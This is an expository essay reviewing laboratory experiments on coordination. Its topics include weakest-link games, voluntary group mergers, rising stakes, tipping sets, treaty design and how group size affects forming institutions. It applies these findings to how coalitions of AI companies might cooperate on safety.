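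As with partner choice, a lasting threat seldom had to be carried out once effort was high, although managers with less accurate information kept firing people for longer, including some who had just been unlucky. Nobody in these experiments could misrepresent their effort, because the computer recorded every choice and workers could not influence the errors in what their manager saw. Outside the laboratory, people who fear exclusion may put their effort into looking good. Croson and colleagues also warn that members may collude or sabotage one another to avoid coming last, and they cite experiments in which people competing for rewards did sabotage each other's work. If AI companies reported on their own safety measures, a rule that excluded the lowest-ranked company might likewise encourage them to conceal problems. This inference suggests that such a coalition would need a way to check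 members' reports before it could safely threaten exclusion based on them.

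## Groups that form, merge and raise their stakes by choice

Weber decided when his groups would grow, and Fehr decided which groups would merge. The members of a real coalition usually make such decisions themselves, and newcomers must also want to join. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave their groups and merge with others in a weakest-link game. Large, efficient groups prevailed in most communities (the sets of players among whom groups could form). An important difference from Weber's game is that members of larger groups could earn more.

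### Why a successful group would want more members

In Weber's game, each member of a group that has settled on 7 earns $0.90 per period, whether the group has two members or twelve. A third person who joins a pair at 7 cannot raise the pair's earnings, but could cost each of them $1.20 in a single period by choosing 1. If Weber had let his pairs decide whether to grow, they would have had good reason not to. In *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision*, Charness and Yang (2008) suspect that large groups in this game find it harder to stay coordinated partly because their members gain nothing from the group's size.

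Yang and colleagues therefore used a game with economies of scale, in which payoffs rise with group size, a feature they describe as necessary for voluntary growth. A calculation with Weber's payoffs, not theirs, gives an idea of how large the gain has to be. Suppose a group whose members all choose 7 is considering a newcomer who will choose either 7 or 1. If the newcomer chooses 7, each member earns the usual $0.90 plus a gain from the larger size. If the newcomer chooses 1, each member loses $0.30 in that period. If the members can then leave the newcomer behind, they go back to earning $0.90 per period. If they can't, suppose everyone falls to 1 and earns $0.30 per period from then on.

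The next table shows the smallest gain, in cents per member per period, that makes admitting the newcomer worthwhile on average.

| Chance that the newcomer chooses 7 | One period left | Ten periods left, members can leave | Ten periods left, members cannot leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.3 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 13.3 | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 30.0 | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| 50% | 120.0 | 12.0 | 66.0 |

If members can leave and ten periods remain, the gain from size needed to justify admitting a doubtful newcomer falls by more than four fifths. The members risk only one bad period, and if the newcomer turns out well, they enjoy the gain for all ten. Without any gain from size, even a newcomer who is 99 percent reliable is not worth the risk.

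In Riedl and colleagues' game, a player's earnings were also proportional to their number of partners. A player in a group of 24 who chose 7 could earn 130 points with 23 reliable partners but only about 40 with seven such partners. This gave players a reason to take back people they had excluded and may help explain why their circles grew to include nearly everyone.

The founders of a coalition of AI companies would likewise welcome others only if some benefit grew with membership. Shared accident reports might be one such benefit, because each new member would have its own experiences to report. This is an inference, and it leaves aside any harm a company might do to the members by staying out.

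### Seed groups and brief dips in effort

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the large groups grew from cores that the researchers call seed groups. These seed groups seemed to establish a norm of making the maximum effort and trusting one another not to panic if effort briefly dipped. Players who had doubts at first eventually adopted the norm too.

Weber's payoffs help explain why the second part matters. Suppose a group of 12 is at 7 and one member slips to 5. The others earn $0.50 that period instead of $0.90. If they expect the same member to choose 5 again, each of them can earn $0.70 by moving down to 5 or $0.50 by staying at 7, so waiting costs 20 cents. But if they all wait, the member who slipped can bring the group back to 7 alone. Everyone then earns $0.90, which is 20 cents more than they would earn at 5, so one period of recovery makes up for one period of waiting.

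The same is true if the member drops all the way to 1. Each period of waiting then costs the others 60 cents, and recovery is worth 60 cents per period. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the dip is likely to be short and the game will continue for a while.

Waiting works only if everybody does it. For one member's patience to pay off in the group of 12, ten others must also hold their effort at 7. If each does so with a probability of 95 percent, all ten do so 60 percent of the time. At 90 percent, this falls to 35 percent. Waiting is therefore a coordination problem too, and a group can have a convention for solving it. The players in Weber's session 1 had developed the opposite convention of lowering their choices ahead of an expected drop.

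Yang and colleagues are rightly cautious about the norm, which they infer from how people played. Players may hold their effort steady because they trust each other, out of habit, or because they are slow to react. Being able to leave the group probably helped, whatever the reason. In an ordinary group, a player worried about a dip can protect themselves only by lowering their effort, which makes the dip worse. The option to leave may make it easier to wait and see.

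The gain from size may also explain why the doubters changed their minds. Someone who stays in a small, cautious group gives up more money as the efficient group grows. If they can see how the efficient group is doing, they also have more evidence that high effort is safe.

When the experiment started over, communities coordinated even faster. Yang and colleagues' players faced the same problem again, so they could apply their experience directly. Van Huyck and colleagues' players had first coordinated when effort was free, which did not help them once effort became costly.

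Large efficient groups were thus more common here than among Weber's informed groups, only a third of which were still at 7 when they reached full size. But Yang and colleagues' players had a reason to grow, could leave, and could choose whether to merge. Weber's players had none of these advantages, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. An earlier experiment by one of the 2017 study's researchers and another researcher isolates the effect of the gain from size, though in a different game.

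### Votes on exclusion and mergers

*Starting small toward voluntary formation of efficient large groups* (Charness and Yang, 2014) reports an experiment on voluntary groups in a public-good game, run at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The 2008 version describes the experiment in detail.

Nine players formed a society and started in three groups of three. In each period, every player had 25 tokens to keep or contribute to the group. The group's total return on a contributed token was 1.455 tokens in a group of three and rose to 2.577 in a group of nine. Since members shared the return equally, a player who contributed a token in the group of nine got back only 0.286 tokens.

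After every three periods, players learned what each member of their own group had contributed on average, as well as the average in each of the other groups. They then made three kinds of decisions:

- Anyone could leave their group.
- Those who stayed could expel a member by majority vote.
- Groups and single players could merge if at least 60 percent of the members on each side agreed.

The new groups played for another three periods, and so on for five rounds. The experimenters then formed new groups of three, gave everyone a new identification number, and ran five more rounds.

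Free riders earn more than contributors in this game, at least until the next vote. The next table shows earnings in tokens per period, assuming that everyone else contributes everything and that an expelled player earns 25, about what such players could expect.

| Group size | Everyone contributes | One free rider earns | Gain from free riding | Later loss from expulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.4 | 49.3 | 12.9 | 11.4 |
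| 6 | 48.4 | 65.3 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| 9 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 17.8 | 39.4 |

In a group of three, a free rider gains slightly more per period before expulsion than they lose per period afterwards. In a group of nine, the loss is more than twice the gain. The gain from size thus gives people both a reason to join a large group and more to lose if the group expels them.

Charness and Yang tested how much group size mattered with a second version, in which the group's return stopped growing at four members. Contributions were only slightly lower, but large groups were much less common and less stable.

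| | Return grows up to nine members | Return stops growing at four |
|---|---|---|
| Number of societies in each half | 7 | 6 |
| Average contribution, leaving out last rounds and single players | 91% | 84% |
| Rounds with a group of at least five, after the first vote | 54 of 56 | 17 of 48 |
| Groups of four or more that stayed intact until the next round | 32 of 41 | 15 of 35 |
| Mergers between groups | 23 | 11 |

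This is good evidence that voluntary groups grow when their members benefit from growth. In both versions, players could expel free riders and merge with good groups, and they contributed generously. When groups of more than four offered no further gain, most players stayed in smaller ones.

In a third version, players stayed in fixed groups of three, six or nine, and contributions fell to between 20 and 30 percent. These players also did not see individual contributions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exit, exclusion and mergers. However, the gap is very large, and Charness and Yang cite earlier evidence that seeing individual contributions makes little difference by itself.

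Players tended to leave their group when they had contributed more than the rest of it and when other groups were doing well. They were more likely to vote for a merger if the other group was large and had contributed a lot. When a merger needs the consent of both groups, either one can turn down a partner with a poor record. This is a major difference from mergers that an experimenter imposes, such as Fehr's, in which a good group could end up with a much worse one.

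The restart had a similar effect to the one in Yang and colleagues' experiment. In seven societies, returns rose with group size up to nine members. In the first half, none of these societies had a group of seven or more right after the first vote, but six had one by the fourth round. In the second half, five already had one after the first vote. Most players were now with different people, so they had evidently learned something about the game, such as the value of merging early, and not just about their old partners.

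Charness and Yang also emphasise what they call redemption. A third of the players (39 of 117) contributed little at first and became high contributors later. Charness and Yang acknowledge that the definition is somewhat arbitrary, and some of these players may have improved just by learning the game. But permanent expulsion would have prevented many of them from rejoining a good group. In another experiment that Charness and Yang cite, where expulsion was irreversible, the remaining players cooperated well, but the group kept losing people and its total earnings suffered.

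Some players had apparently contributed in earlier rounds only to stay in a good group. No votes followed the last round, so players could then free ride without consequences. In the second half, the share of players who contributed nothing in the last round rose from 20 percent in its first period to 27 percent in the next and 46 percent in the final one.

For these reasons the results do not transfer directly to a weakest-link game, where confident players need no threat to keep their effort high. But a single bad member does far less harm in the public-good game. If one person in a group of nine contributes nothing, each of the others loses about 7 of 64 tokens. A majority vote that removes most free riders may therefore be enough for a public good but fail to protect a group that depends on its weakest member.

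### What makes a core start well

Even a small core may start badly, as most of the groups of three did in the earlier results Weber collected. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022) asked in *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships* whether members' relationships before the game could predict which groups would do well.

The researchers measured how close each member felt to each of the others. Participants chose which of seven pairs of circles, overlapping to different degrees, best described their connection with the other person. They also rated from 1 to 7 how well the word "we" described the two of them. The researchers averaged the two answers to get a closeness rating. To get a group's cohesion, they averaged the lowest rating each member gave, so a group scores highly only if nobody in it feels distant from anyone else.

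The first study took place at the University of Nottingham with 260 students. Each invited student brought three people who all knew each other. Gächter and colleagues kept 47 of the resulting groups together and created another 18 by mixing members of different groups of friends. On the seven-point scale, average cohesion was 3.81 in the groups of friends and 1.84 in the mixed groups.

The groups of four then played eight periods of a weakest-link game with efforts from 1 to 5. Each player earned, in points,

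190 − 50 × own effort + 60 × minimum

Effort costs five sixths of its return, which raises the trust threshold from 50 percent in Weber's game to 83 percent. To reach it, a player has to be 94 percent sure of each of the three others, if they decide independently. Gächter and colleagues chose these payoffs because they expected groups of strangers to fail. By the last period, about 90 percent of the mixed groups had fallen to a minimum of 1.

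More cohesive groups did better. Because the result was new, Gächter and colleagues preregistered a replication and hired a laboratory at the University of Birmingham to run it. They took no part in collecting the data.

| | Nottingham | Birmingham |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 65 | 69 |
| Increase in the minimum per point of cohesion, first period | 0.31 (p = 0.014) | 0.32 (p = 0.002) |
| Increase in the minimum per point of cohesion, last period | 0.55 (p < 0.001) | 0.41 (p < 0.001) |
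| Share of the variation in last-period minima that cohesion explains | 24% | 18% |

A two-point difference, about the gap between the average group of friends and the average mixed group in Nottingham, therefore goes with a last-period minimum 0.8 to 1.1 steps higher. Highly cohesive groups started with a higher minimum and kept it, while the minimum fell in less cohesive groups. In all kinds of groups, members learned to match each other's effort, and by the last period they wasted little effort above the minimum. Cohesion mainly predicted whether they settled on a good equilibrium or a bad one.

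Participants rated each other after the game, so a successful game might have made them feel closer. Gächter and colleagues checked this with another 172 people, who rated each other a week before playing and again afterwards. Their groups' cohesion hardly changed (the before and after measures had a correlation of 0.93), and the small changes had no detectable connection with how well the group had played.

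Something else about cohesive groups may still have made them successful. For example, friends tend to resemble each other, and similar people may find it easier to guess what the others will do. Cohesion remained the strongest predictor after Gächter and colleagues controlled for many such characteristics, but they acknowledge that their results are correlational. They also considered whether friends had planned to share their winnings, and found this an unlikely explanation.

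In the replication, the researchers asked players what minimum they expected and measured how much they cared about other people's earnings. Expectations explained much more of the connection between cohesion and effort than concern for others' earnings did. People in close groups apparently chose high numbers mainly because they thought their friends would, with generosity playing only a small part. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but the result fits Weber's view that the main difficulty is strategic uncertainty.

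None of these groups grew, and growth may quickly dilute the cohesion of a core. Suppose three friends all rate each other 5, so their cohesion is 5. A stranger then joins, and the stranger and the friends rate each other 1. Everyone's lowest rating is now 1, so the group's cohesion is also 1. Even a simple average of all the ratings would fall from 5 to 3. The newcomer and the friends then need some other reason to expect high effort from each other. A record of high minima, like the one Weber's informed entrants saw, could give the newcomer a reason, and an entry exam like Salmon and Weber's could give the friends one.

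If these findings carried over to AI companies, a coalition might do better to start with a few companies that already trust each other than with all of the largest ones. But the findings concern friendships between students, which differ considerably from relations between competing firms, where a chief executive's trust in a rival may not survive a change of management.

### Raising the stakes instead of the size

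A group can also keep the same members throughout, starting with a small effort for a small reward and moving on to larger efforts and rewards later. *A mechanism overcoming coordination failure based on gradualism and endogeneity* (Kamijo, Ozono and Shimizu, 2015) tested whether this helps and whether the next step should depend on success in the previous one.

They recruited 208 students at Waseda University in Japan, who played in groups of four for 20 periods. Players could choose an effort of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 60, and each earned, in points,

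60 − own effort + 2 × minimum

In most groups, however, a cap limited how much effort they could choose. The experiment had four versions, each with 13 groups:

- The cap was 60 from the beginning.
- The cap started at 10 and rose by 10 every period until it reached 60, whatever the group did.
- The cap started at 10 and rose by 10 only after all four members had chosen the highest effort it allowed.
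- The cap rose in the same way after a success, but after a failure it fell to the group's latest minimum.

Players knew the rule for their group before they began. After each period they learned the minimum but not who had chosen it.

In theory, the cap should not affect how much trust the players need. With a cap of 10, a player risks 10 points to gain 10, and with a cap of 60, they risk 60 to gain 60, so the threshold is one half in both cases. A low cap can still help by making players more optimistic about each other, or by reassuring people who dislike large risks. Starting with a low cap also forfeits few points. A group that succeeds in every period under a rising cap earns 2,250 points per player over the whole experiment, compared with 2,400 for a group that can choose 60 from the start and always does.

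| Rule for the cap | Groups with a minimum of 60 in the last period | Groups with a minimum of 0 | Average minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60 | 1 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 20.0 |
| Rises automatically | 2 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 17.7 |
| Rises after success | 7 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 33.8 |
| Rises after success, falls after failure | 8 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 40.8 |

The automatic rise did not help. When the next step depended on success, more than half of the groups reached the best outcome and stayed there until the end. Kamijo and colleagues found no significant difference between any two versions in the last period after correcting for the number of comparisons. But if the two versions with a success condition are pooled, and so are the two without one, 15 of 26 groups ended at 60 with the condition and 3 of 26 without it. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.001. This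 is fairly strong evidence, although the decision to pool the versions came after seeing the results.

Much of the difference arose in the first period, when all the groups with a rising cap faced the same choice between 0 and 10. Under the automatic rule, 81 percent of players chose 10, compared with 97 percent with a success condition. If players choose independently, the chances that all four members of a group choose 10 are 43 and 89 percent, respectively. The actual shares of successful groups were very similar, at 6 of 13 (46 percent) and 23 of 26 (88 percent).

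The success condition gives players an additional reason to choose 10. A success in the first period raises each player's earnings only from 60 points to 70, but it also makes it possible to earn 120 points per period later. Each player knows that the others have the same reason. The automatic rule does not provide this reason, because the cap rises even if a player chooses 0 in the first period and the group fails.

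The first period also had lasting effects. Of the 29 groups with a rising cap that succeeded in that period, 19 later reached 60, but none of the 10 that failed did. A group that has just failed faces a harder task if the cap rises automatically, but can try the easier one again if the cap rises only after success.

The benefit of lowering the cap after a failure is less certain. Kamijo and colleagues report that groups recovered in the next period after 31 of 33 failures when the cap fell, but after only 7 of 90 when it stayed the same. However, recovery meant only that all four players chose the highest effort the current cap allowed. Suppose a group with a cap of 40 fails because someone chooses 20. The cap then falls to 20, which every member had just matched or exceeded, so success requires little new trust. Under the rule's formula, a minimum of 0 lowers the cap to 0, which leaves the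 players nothing to choose. The high recovery rate is therefore partly a result of the rule itself. Kamijo and colleagues did find higher average minima from the sixth period on when the cap could fall, but only one more group ended at 60.

Kamijo and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which players could only contribute a fixed amount or nothing. In that experiment, a gradual increase worked without a success condition and led to more coordination than either a sudden increase or high stakes from the beginning. They suggest that the smaller set of choices may explain the difference, or that their own steps of 10 were too large. A nervous player who can choose intermediate amounts might keep contributing the same amount when the cap rises. They conclude in the published article, *Overcoming coordination failure using a mechanism based on gradualism and endogeneity*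 (Kamijo, Ozono and Shimizu, 2015), that a gradual increase may not always work by itself but that tying it to the group's results can strengthen it.

This supports Weber's suggestion that a group should grow when it meets some condition rather than on a fixed timetable, although Kamijo and colleagues changed the stakes and kept the membership constant. Voluntary growth with economies of scale changes both the membership and the stakes, because each merger adds people and gives everyone more to gain. A group that merges only after a period of high effort would therefore apply the same kind of success condition.

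A safety coalition could similarly agree on a modest standard and commit itself to a stricter one once every member had met the first. These results suggest that members should know about the next step in advance, since that knowledge gave Kamijo and colleagues' players an extra reason to succeed at the first. It would be harder to reproduce two features of the laboratory, where the computer announced the true minimum after every period and players lost only a few points by spending a period at a low cap. A coalition that starts with an easy standard accepts the risks that standard leaves in place until its members are ready for the next one.

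## Coalitions whose outsiders still affect the result

The students waiting to join Weber's groups could not lower the minimum, and Riedl and colleagues' players could refuse to interact with a low performer. Countries fighting a disease lack these protections. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, describe controlling COVID-19 as a weakest-link problem, because an outbreak in one country puts all the others at risk, however careful they have been. Closing borders works like exclusion, but Caparrós and Finus question how effective it can remain in a connected world. They also give the example of polio, where two of the three types of wild virus are gone, but the campaign against the third has gone on for many years and even small disruptions can prevent eradication.

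Other problems have the same structure. In an earlier working paper, *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, Caparrós and Finus name migration policy, measures against money laundering and biodiversity conservation. In each case, the conduct of parties outside the coalition still affects its members.

### A reliable core in a world of twelve

Suppose 12 players with Weber's payoffs all share one minimum, and some of them form a core whose members trust each other completely. A core member choosing between 7 and 1 still needs at least a 50 percent chance that every outsider will choose 7. The next table shows how much trust this requires if outsiders decide independently. The first row is for a player without a coalition.

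| Members of the core | Outsiders | Trust needed in each outsider | Expected payoff from choosing 7 if each outsider is 90% likely to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.94 | $0.08 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.93 | $0.12 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.89 | $0.34 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.71 | $0.67 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.50 | $0.78 |

Choosing 1 earns $0.30 for certain. A perfectly reliable pair is therefore hardly better off than two strangers, whereas in Weber's experiment each member of the pair would have earned $0.90 while the others waited. Even in a core of six, each member gains only four cents on average by choosing 7 instead of 1 when each outsider is 90 percent reliable. Most of the improvement comes when the last few outsiders join the core.

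A small core also has trouble building a record of success. Weber's informed entrants had seen a minimum of 7. If outsiders keep the minimum at 1, core members who choose 7 lose 30 cents every period, and anyone who sees only the minimum will conclude that high effort has failed. The core would have to make its members' individual efforts visible, and even then it could show only good conduct, not good results. A small coalition of careful AI companies might have the same difficulty attracting others, although this is an inference.

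The core does make high effort safer for the outsiders. If six players have reliably committed to 7, an outsider faces only five other uncommitted players and needs a trust of 0.87 in each, compared with 0.94 without a core. If ten have committed, the outsider needs a trust of 0.50 in the one other uncommitted player. A large enough core might therefore bring in the rest without persuading them one by one.

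### When enough adopters bring in the rest

Heal and Kunreuther (2010) studied this possibility in general. They call a set of players a tipping set if, once those players adopt a practice, everyone else's best choice is to adopt it too. Their interest began with airline security after the September 11, 2001 attacks. In their model, an airline that invests in security is more likely to get the full benefit if many other airlines also invest.

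One of their examples has ten players. An adopter earns one unit for every other adopter, and anyone who does not adopt earns 4. The first adopter therefore earns nothing until others join. But once five have adopted, each of the others can earn at least 5 by adopting, so they all do, and everyone earns 9. If players earn only 0.5 without adopting, a single adopter is enough to bring in the rest. That adopter gives up 0.5 at first and earns 9 once the others have joined.

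Heal and Kunreuther prove that if each additional adopter raises everyone else's gain from adopting by at least some fixed amount, and there are enough players, then a tipping set exists that leaves out more than one player. The larger the fixed amount, the fewer adopters it takes to tip the rest. If some players' adoption raises the others' gains more, the smallest tipping set consists of the most influential players.

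A pure weakest-link game does not meet this condition. With Weber's payoffs, a player who moves from 1 to 7 loses 60 cents if anyone else stays at 1, whether one player does or ten do. If a core of ten has committed to 7 and both outsiders are at 1, neither outsider gains by moving up alone, so they may stay there indefinitely. Only a core of 11 ensures that the last outsider gains by moving up. Heal and Kunreuther call a set of all but one player trivial, because such a set can always tip a game in which universal adoption is an equilibrium.

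A coalition can therefore tip the rest into joining only if partial adoption provides partial protection. Whether it does depends on the problem. For example, if half of all countries control a disease well, the disease may reach the others less often, even though it has not disappeared.

The player best placed to tip the others may not want to. In another of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, adopters again earn one unit per other adopter, but the ten players earn different amounts without adopting: 0.91 for the first, 1.82 for the second and so on up to 9.10 for the tenth. If the tenth player adopts, the first can earn 1 instead of 0.91 and follows, which allows the second to earn 2 instead of 1.82, and the cascade continues until all have adopted. Nobody else can start it. But the tenth player ends up with 9 instead of 9.10, while the first goes from 0.91 to 9. The others would gain a great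 deal by compensating the tenth player for the lost 0.10, but without compensation the tenth player does better by not adopting.

### Voting for a treaty that tips

Governments often have some choice in the kind of agreement they make. A treaty that limits emissions leaves each country tempted to rely on the others' cuts. Setting a technical standard by treaty may be less efficient, but if the technology becomes more useful as more countries adopt it, adoption can tip, meaning that once enough countries have adopted the standard, the rest have reason to follow. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested whether people recognise this advantage.

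Students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of five. At the start of each of four phases, they voted on whether to play a prisoner's dilemma or a tipping game for the next five rounds, and everyone could see the votes. For half of the groups, the tipping game was as good as full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, while the other half had a costlier version. A player earned the following amounts in each round:

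| Game and choice | No other contributors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, do not contribute | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Tipping game, contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Costlier tipping game, contribute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Either tipping game, do not contribute | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, contributing in the tipping games is better once two others do so, or three in the costlier version.

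All 20 groups that could choose the cheaper tipping game were playing it by the second phase. The 20 groups offered the costlier version all started with the prisoner's dilemma, apparently because they could earn 10 points in it instead of 8. Ten of them never left it. Among the groups playing the prisoner's dilemma in this treatment, contributions fell from 62 percent in the first round to 5 percent in the twentieth. Groups that chose either tipping game reached full contributions.

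The groups that stayed with the prisoner's dilemma had cooperated somewhat better in it than the groups that left, which made them less willing to switch. Because groups chose their own game, those that stayed might also have done worse in the tipping game than those that switched. Barrett and Dannenberg have some evidence against this. Among players who voted for the prisoner's dilemma both before and after the majority moved their group to the tipping game, 75 percent earned more after the move.

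So a tipping treaty needs a tipping point that the coalition can reach, and enough members who prefer a reliable second-best result to a better one that will probably fail. The public vote helped with the first condition, because three votes for the costlier game suggested that three people would contribute.

### Benefits that only members receive

If partial adoption brings no benefit by itself, a coalition can add a reward. Suppose players with Weber's payoffs receive an extra 30 cents per period for choosing 7. Choosing 7 is worthwhile if there is at least a 25 percent chance that everyone else will, down from 50 percent without the reward. In the world of 12 players, a reliable pair would need to see at least a 0.87 chance that each outsider chooses 7, down from 0.93, and a core of six would need 0.79, down from 0.89. If the reward exceeds 60 cents, choosing 7 is best whatever the others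 do. If outsiders can get the reward by joining, they also become more likely to choose 7.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed such an arrangement for climate policy in 2015 and called it a climate club. As Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) explain in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, members would adopt a common carbon tax, trade freely with each other and put a tariff on imports from everyone else. Non-members would still benefit from a more stable climate, but they would lose favorable access to the members' markets. Nordhaus found that all countries, some or none would join, depending on the tax and the tariff.

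His analysis assumes that all countries agree beforehand not to retaliate against the club's tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries would keep this promise, because a country facing a tariff gains by imposing one in return. With retaliation, the first members would face tariffs from nearly everyone. The club then either fails completely or becomes another coordination problem, in which joining pays only if the number of other members exceeds

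(N − 1)/2 + f/(2t)

N is the number of countries, f is what a country saves by not reducing its emissions, and t is what it gains from having free trade rather than mutual tariffs with one partner. Since f and t are both positive, a country gains from joining only if more than half of the others join.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested such clubs in groups of five with f set at 3. When t was also 3, a player gained by joining if at least three others joined. When t was 1, a player gained only if all four others joined, so a single refusal could spoil the result, as in a weakest-link game. Each group could vote in four phases to link trade to the public good. Under one rule, a single vote created the link, and all players could then choose freely. Under the other, the link needed three votes when t was 3 and four when t was 1, and those who had voted for it had to contribute for the next five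 rounds.

| Value of trade | Rule | Groups that tried the link | Groups that then coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (t = 3) | One vote, nobody bound | 19 of 20 | 15 |
| High (t = 3) | Three votes, supporters bound | 19 of 20 | Almost all |
| Low (t = 1) | One vote, nobody bound | 20 of 20 | Fewer than half |
| Low (t = 1) | Four votes, supporters bound | 15 of 20 | 15 |

The binding rule mattered most where a single refusal could spoil the result. Fewer groups tried the link under this rule, but those that did were safe, because once four members were bound to contribute, the fifth earned more by joining than by staying out.

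International treaties often have a similar rule and enter into force only after a certain number of countries have joined. A country then risks little by signing early, because it has no obligations if too few others follow. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which combined a minimum number of members with a ban on trade with outsiders in certain ozone-depleting chemicals. In the world of 12 without any reward, the same reasoning would call for a treaty that takes effect once 11 players have signed, but it would protect them only if it actually bound them.

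### Members who want different standards

All the players in Weber's game would choose 7 if they could set the minimum for everyone. Countries usually disagree about what minimum to set, because high standards cost some of them more or benefit them less. Caparrós and Finus (2020) analysed what an agreement can achieve when countries differ in this way in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*.

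In their model, each country has a preferred level of effort, the one it would choose if it could count on the others to match it. A country will match the others up to this level but no further. Without an agreement, the best the countries can achieve is the lowest preferred level among them. If the countries are identical, this is also the best outcome for the group, so in theory an agreement adds nothing. In practice it may still help people coordinate, as Caparrós and colleagues found with teams of identical players.

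If the countries prefer different levels, an agreement can raise the minimum only if it includes the country with the lowest preferred level, because that country otherwise still sets the minimum for everyone. A higher minimum makes this country worse off, so it will stay only if other members compensate it. If the weakest-link description also fits AI safety, one can infer that a coalition of AI companies would not raise the minimum if it left out the least careful developer.

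Compensation works better for some groups than for others. In this illustration, which does not come from Caparrós and Finus, each of five countries gets a payoff equal to its preferred level times the minimum effort, minus half the square of its own effort. In both groups below, the average preferred level is 4, which is also the minimum that gives the five countries the highest total payoff.

| Preferred levels | Minimum without agreement | Total payoff without agreement | Total payoff if all join | Total that countries could get by each leaving alone |
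|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 2 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 2, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 2 | 30 | 40 | 41.7 |

An agreement can keep all five countries only if it has enough to give each of them at least what it could get by leaving. The first group can do this easily, because the minimum falls back to 2 if any member leaves, and the country that prefers 12 gains so much from the agreement that it can compensate the other four. The second group cannot, because if one of the four more ambitious countries leaves, the others still find it worthwhile to compensate the weakest, and the minimum falls only from 4 to about 3.9. The country that left then gets nearly the same protection without helping to compensate the weakest.

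Caparrós and Finus conclude that large differences between members can help an agreement survive if most members want similar levels and one or two want far more. They think this describes relations between rich and poor countries in a pandemic better than relations within the European Union. An agreement among all countries may be easier to sustain than a smaller one. However, there tends to be less to gain from an agreement under the distributions that make it stable.

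When Caparrós and Finus applied their theory to the pandemic, they noted that experiments on such teams still needed to include unequal players and payments between members. Even players who agree on the payoffs may disagree about what is fair. *The Role of Fairness Ideals in Coordination Failure and Success* (Baranski, Reuben and Riedl, 2025) examines this aspect of coordination.

### Forming an institution in groups of four, eight and twelve

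A coalition that needs nearly everybody to join has to get many parties to agree. In *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) tested how much harder this becomes as the group grows. They used a public-good game, in which outsiders gain from staying out, so their results do not transfer directly to weakest-link problems.

In each of 20 rounds, players received 10 points and could first volunteer for an institution that would bind its members to contribute all 10. The volunteers learned how many had volunteered and then voted, and the institution formed only if they all agreed. Members then paid a fee of one point each, while everyone else chose freely how much to contribute. Total contributions were multiplied by 2.4 and split equally among all players, members or not.

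Detemple and Kosfeld chose these numbers so that the incentives depended only on the share of the group that joined. If nobody contributes, everyone earns 10 points. If half of the group joins an institution and nobody else contributes, each member earns 11 points. If 11 of 12 players join, each member earns 21 points and the free-riding outsider earns 32. If all 12 join, everyone earns 23.

| | 4 players | 8 players | 12 players |
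|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 14 | 15 | 11 |
| Rate at which institutions formed | 41% | 15% | 11% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 | 5.99 | 3.17 | 2.40 |
| Rounds in which everyone volunteered | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Groups with a member who always voted against incomplete institutions | 42% | 77% | 90% |

Institutions formed significantly less often in groups of 8 and 12 than in groups of 4, but the difference between 8 and 12 was not significant. Once an institution had formed, contributions were about as high in large groups as in small ones.

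In all three group sizes, around 20 percent of players who had the chance always voted against an institution that included at least three quarters of the group but not everyone. Larger groups were more likely to contain such a player because they had more players, and the unanimity rule let that one person block the rest. The vote was therefore also a weakest-link problem, since the least willing volunteer decided the result for everyone.

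Outsiders were less likely to volunteer in larger groups after volunteers rejected a nearly complete institution. In the next round, each outsider volunteered 45 percent of the time in groups of four, but only 28 percent in the larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld suggest that people may feel less social pressure in a larger group, or find it easier to excuse themselves, but they did not test these explanations.

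Unanimity was far less harmful in Caparrós and colleagues' weakest-link groups of eight, where most proposed teams went ahead under the standard payoffs. People who stayed out of those teams could not free-ride on them. The harm a unanimity rule does to a real coalition may therefore depend on how much outsiders gain by staying out. A majority vote would stop one person from blocking the others, but as Detemple and Kosfeld point out, many groups have no authority that could enforce the result on those who voted against it.

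## Coalitions of AI companies

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety, even if all of them would prefer a more careful industry. They thought companies would be more likely to cooperate if they trusted each other more, gained more from cooperating and lost less when another company didn't cooperate. It would also help if companies gained less by exploiting the caution of others and lost more when nobody was careful.

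AI companies have since made at least three attempts to cooperate on safety. Four founded an industry body in 2023, sixteen made public commitments in Seoul in 2024, and in 2026 several company leaders called for slower development and signed an accord at the White House. Nobody designed these attempts around the laboratory findings, so any comparison with those findings is an inference.

### Prisoner's dilemma or weakest link

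*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so evidence that its rivals are careful will not change its decision. In a weakest-link game, such evidence could be enough to persuade a company to be careful too.

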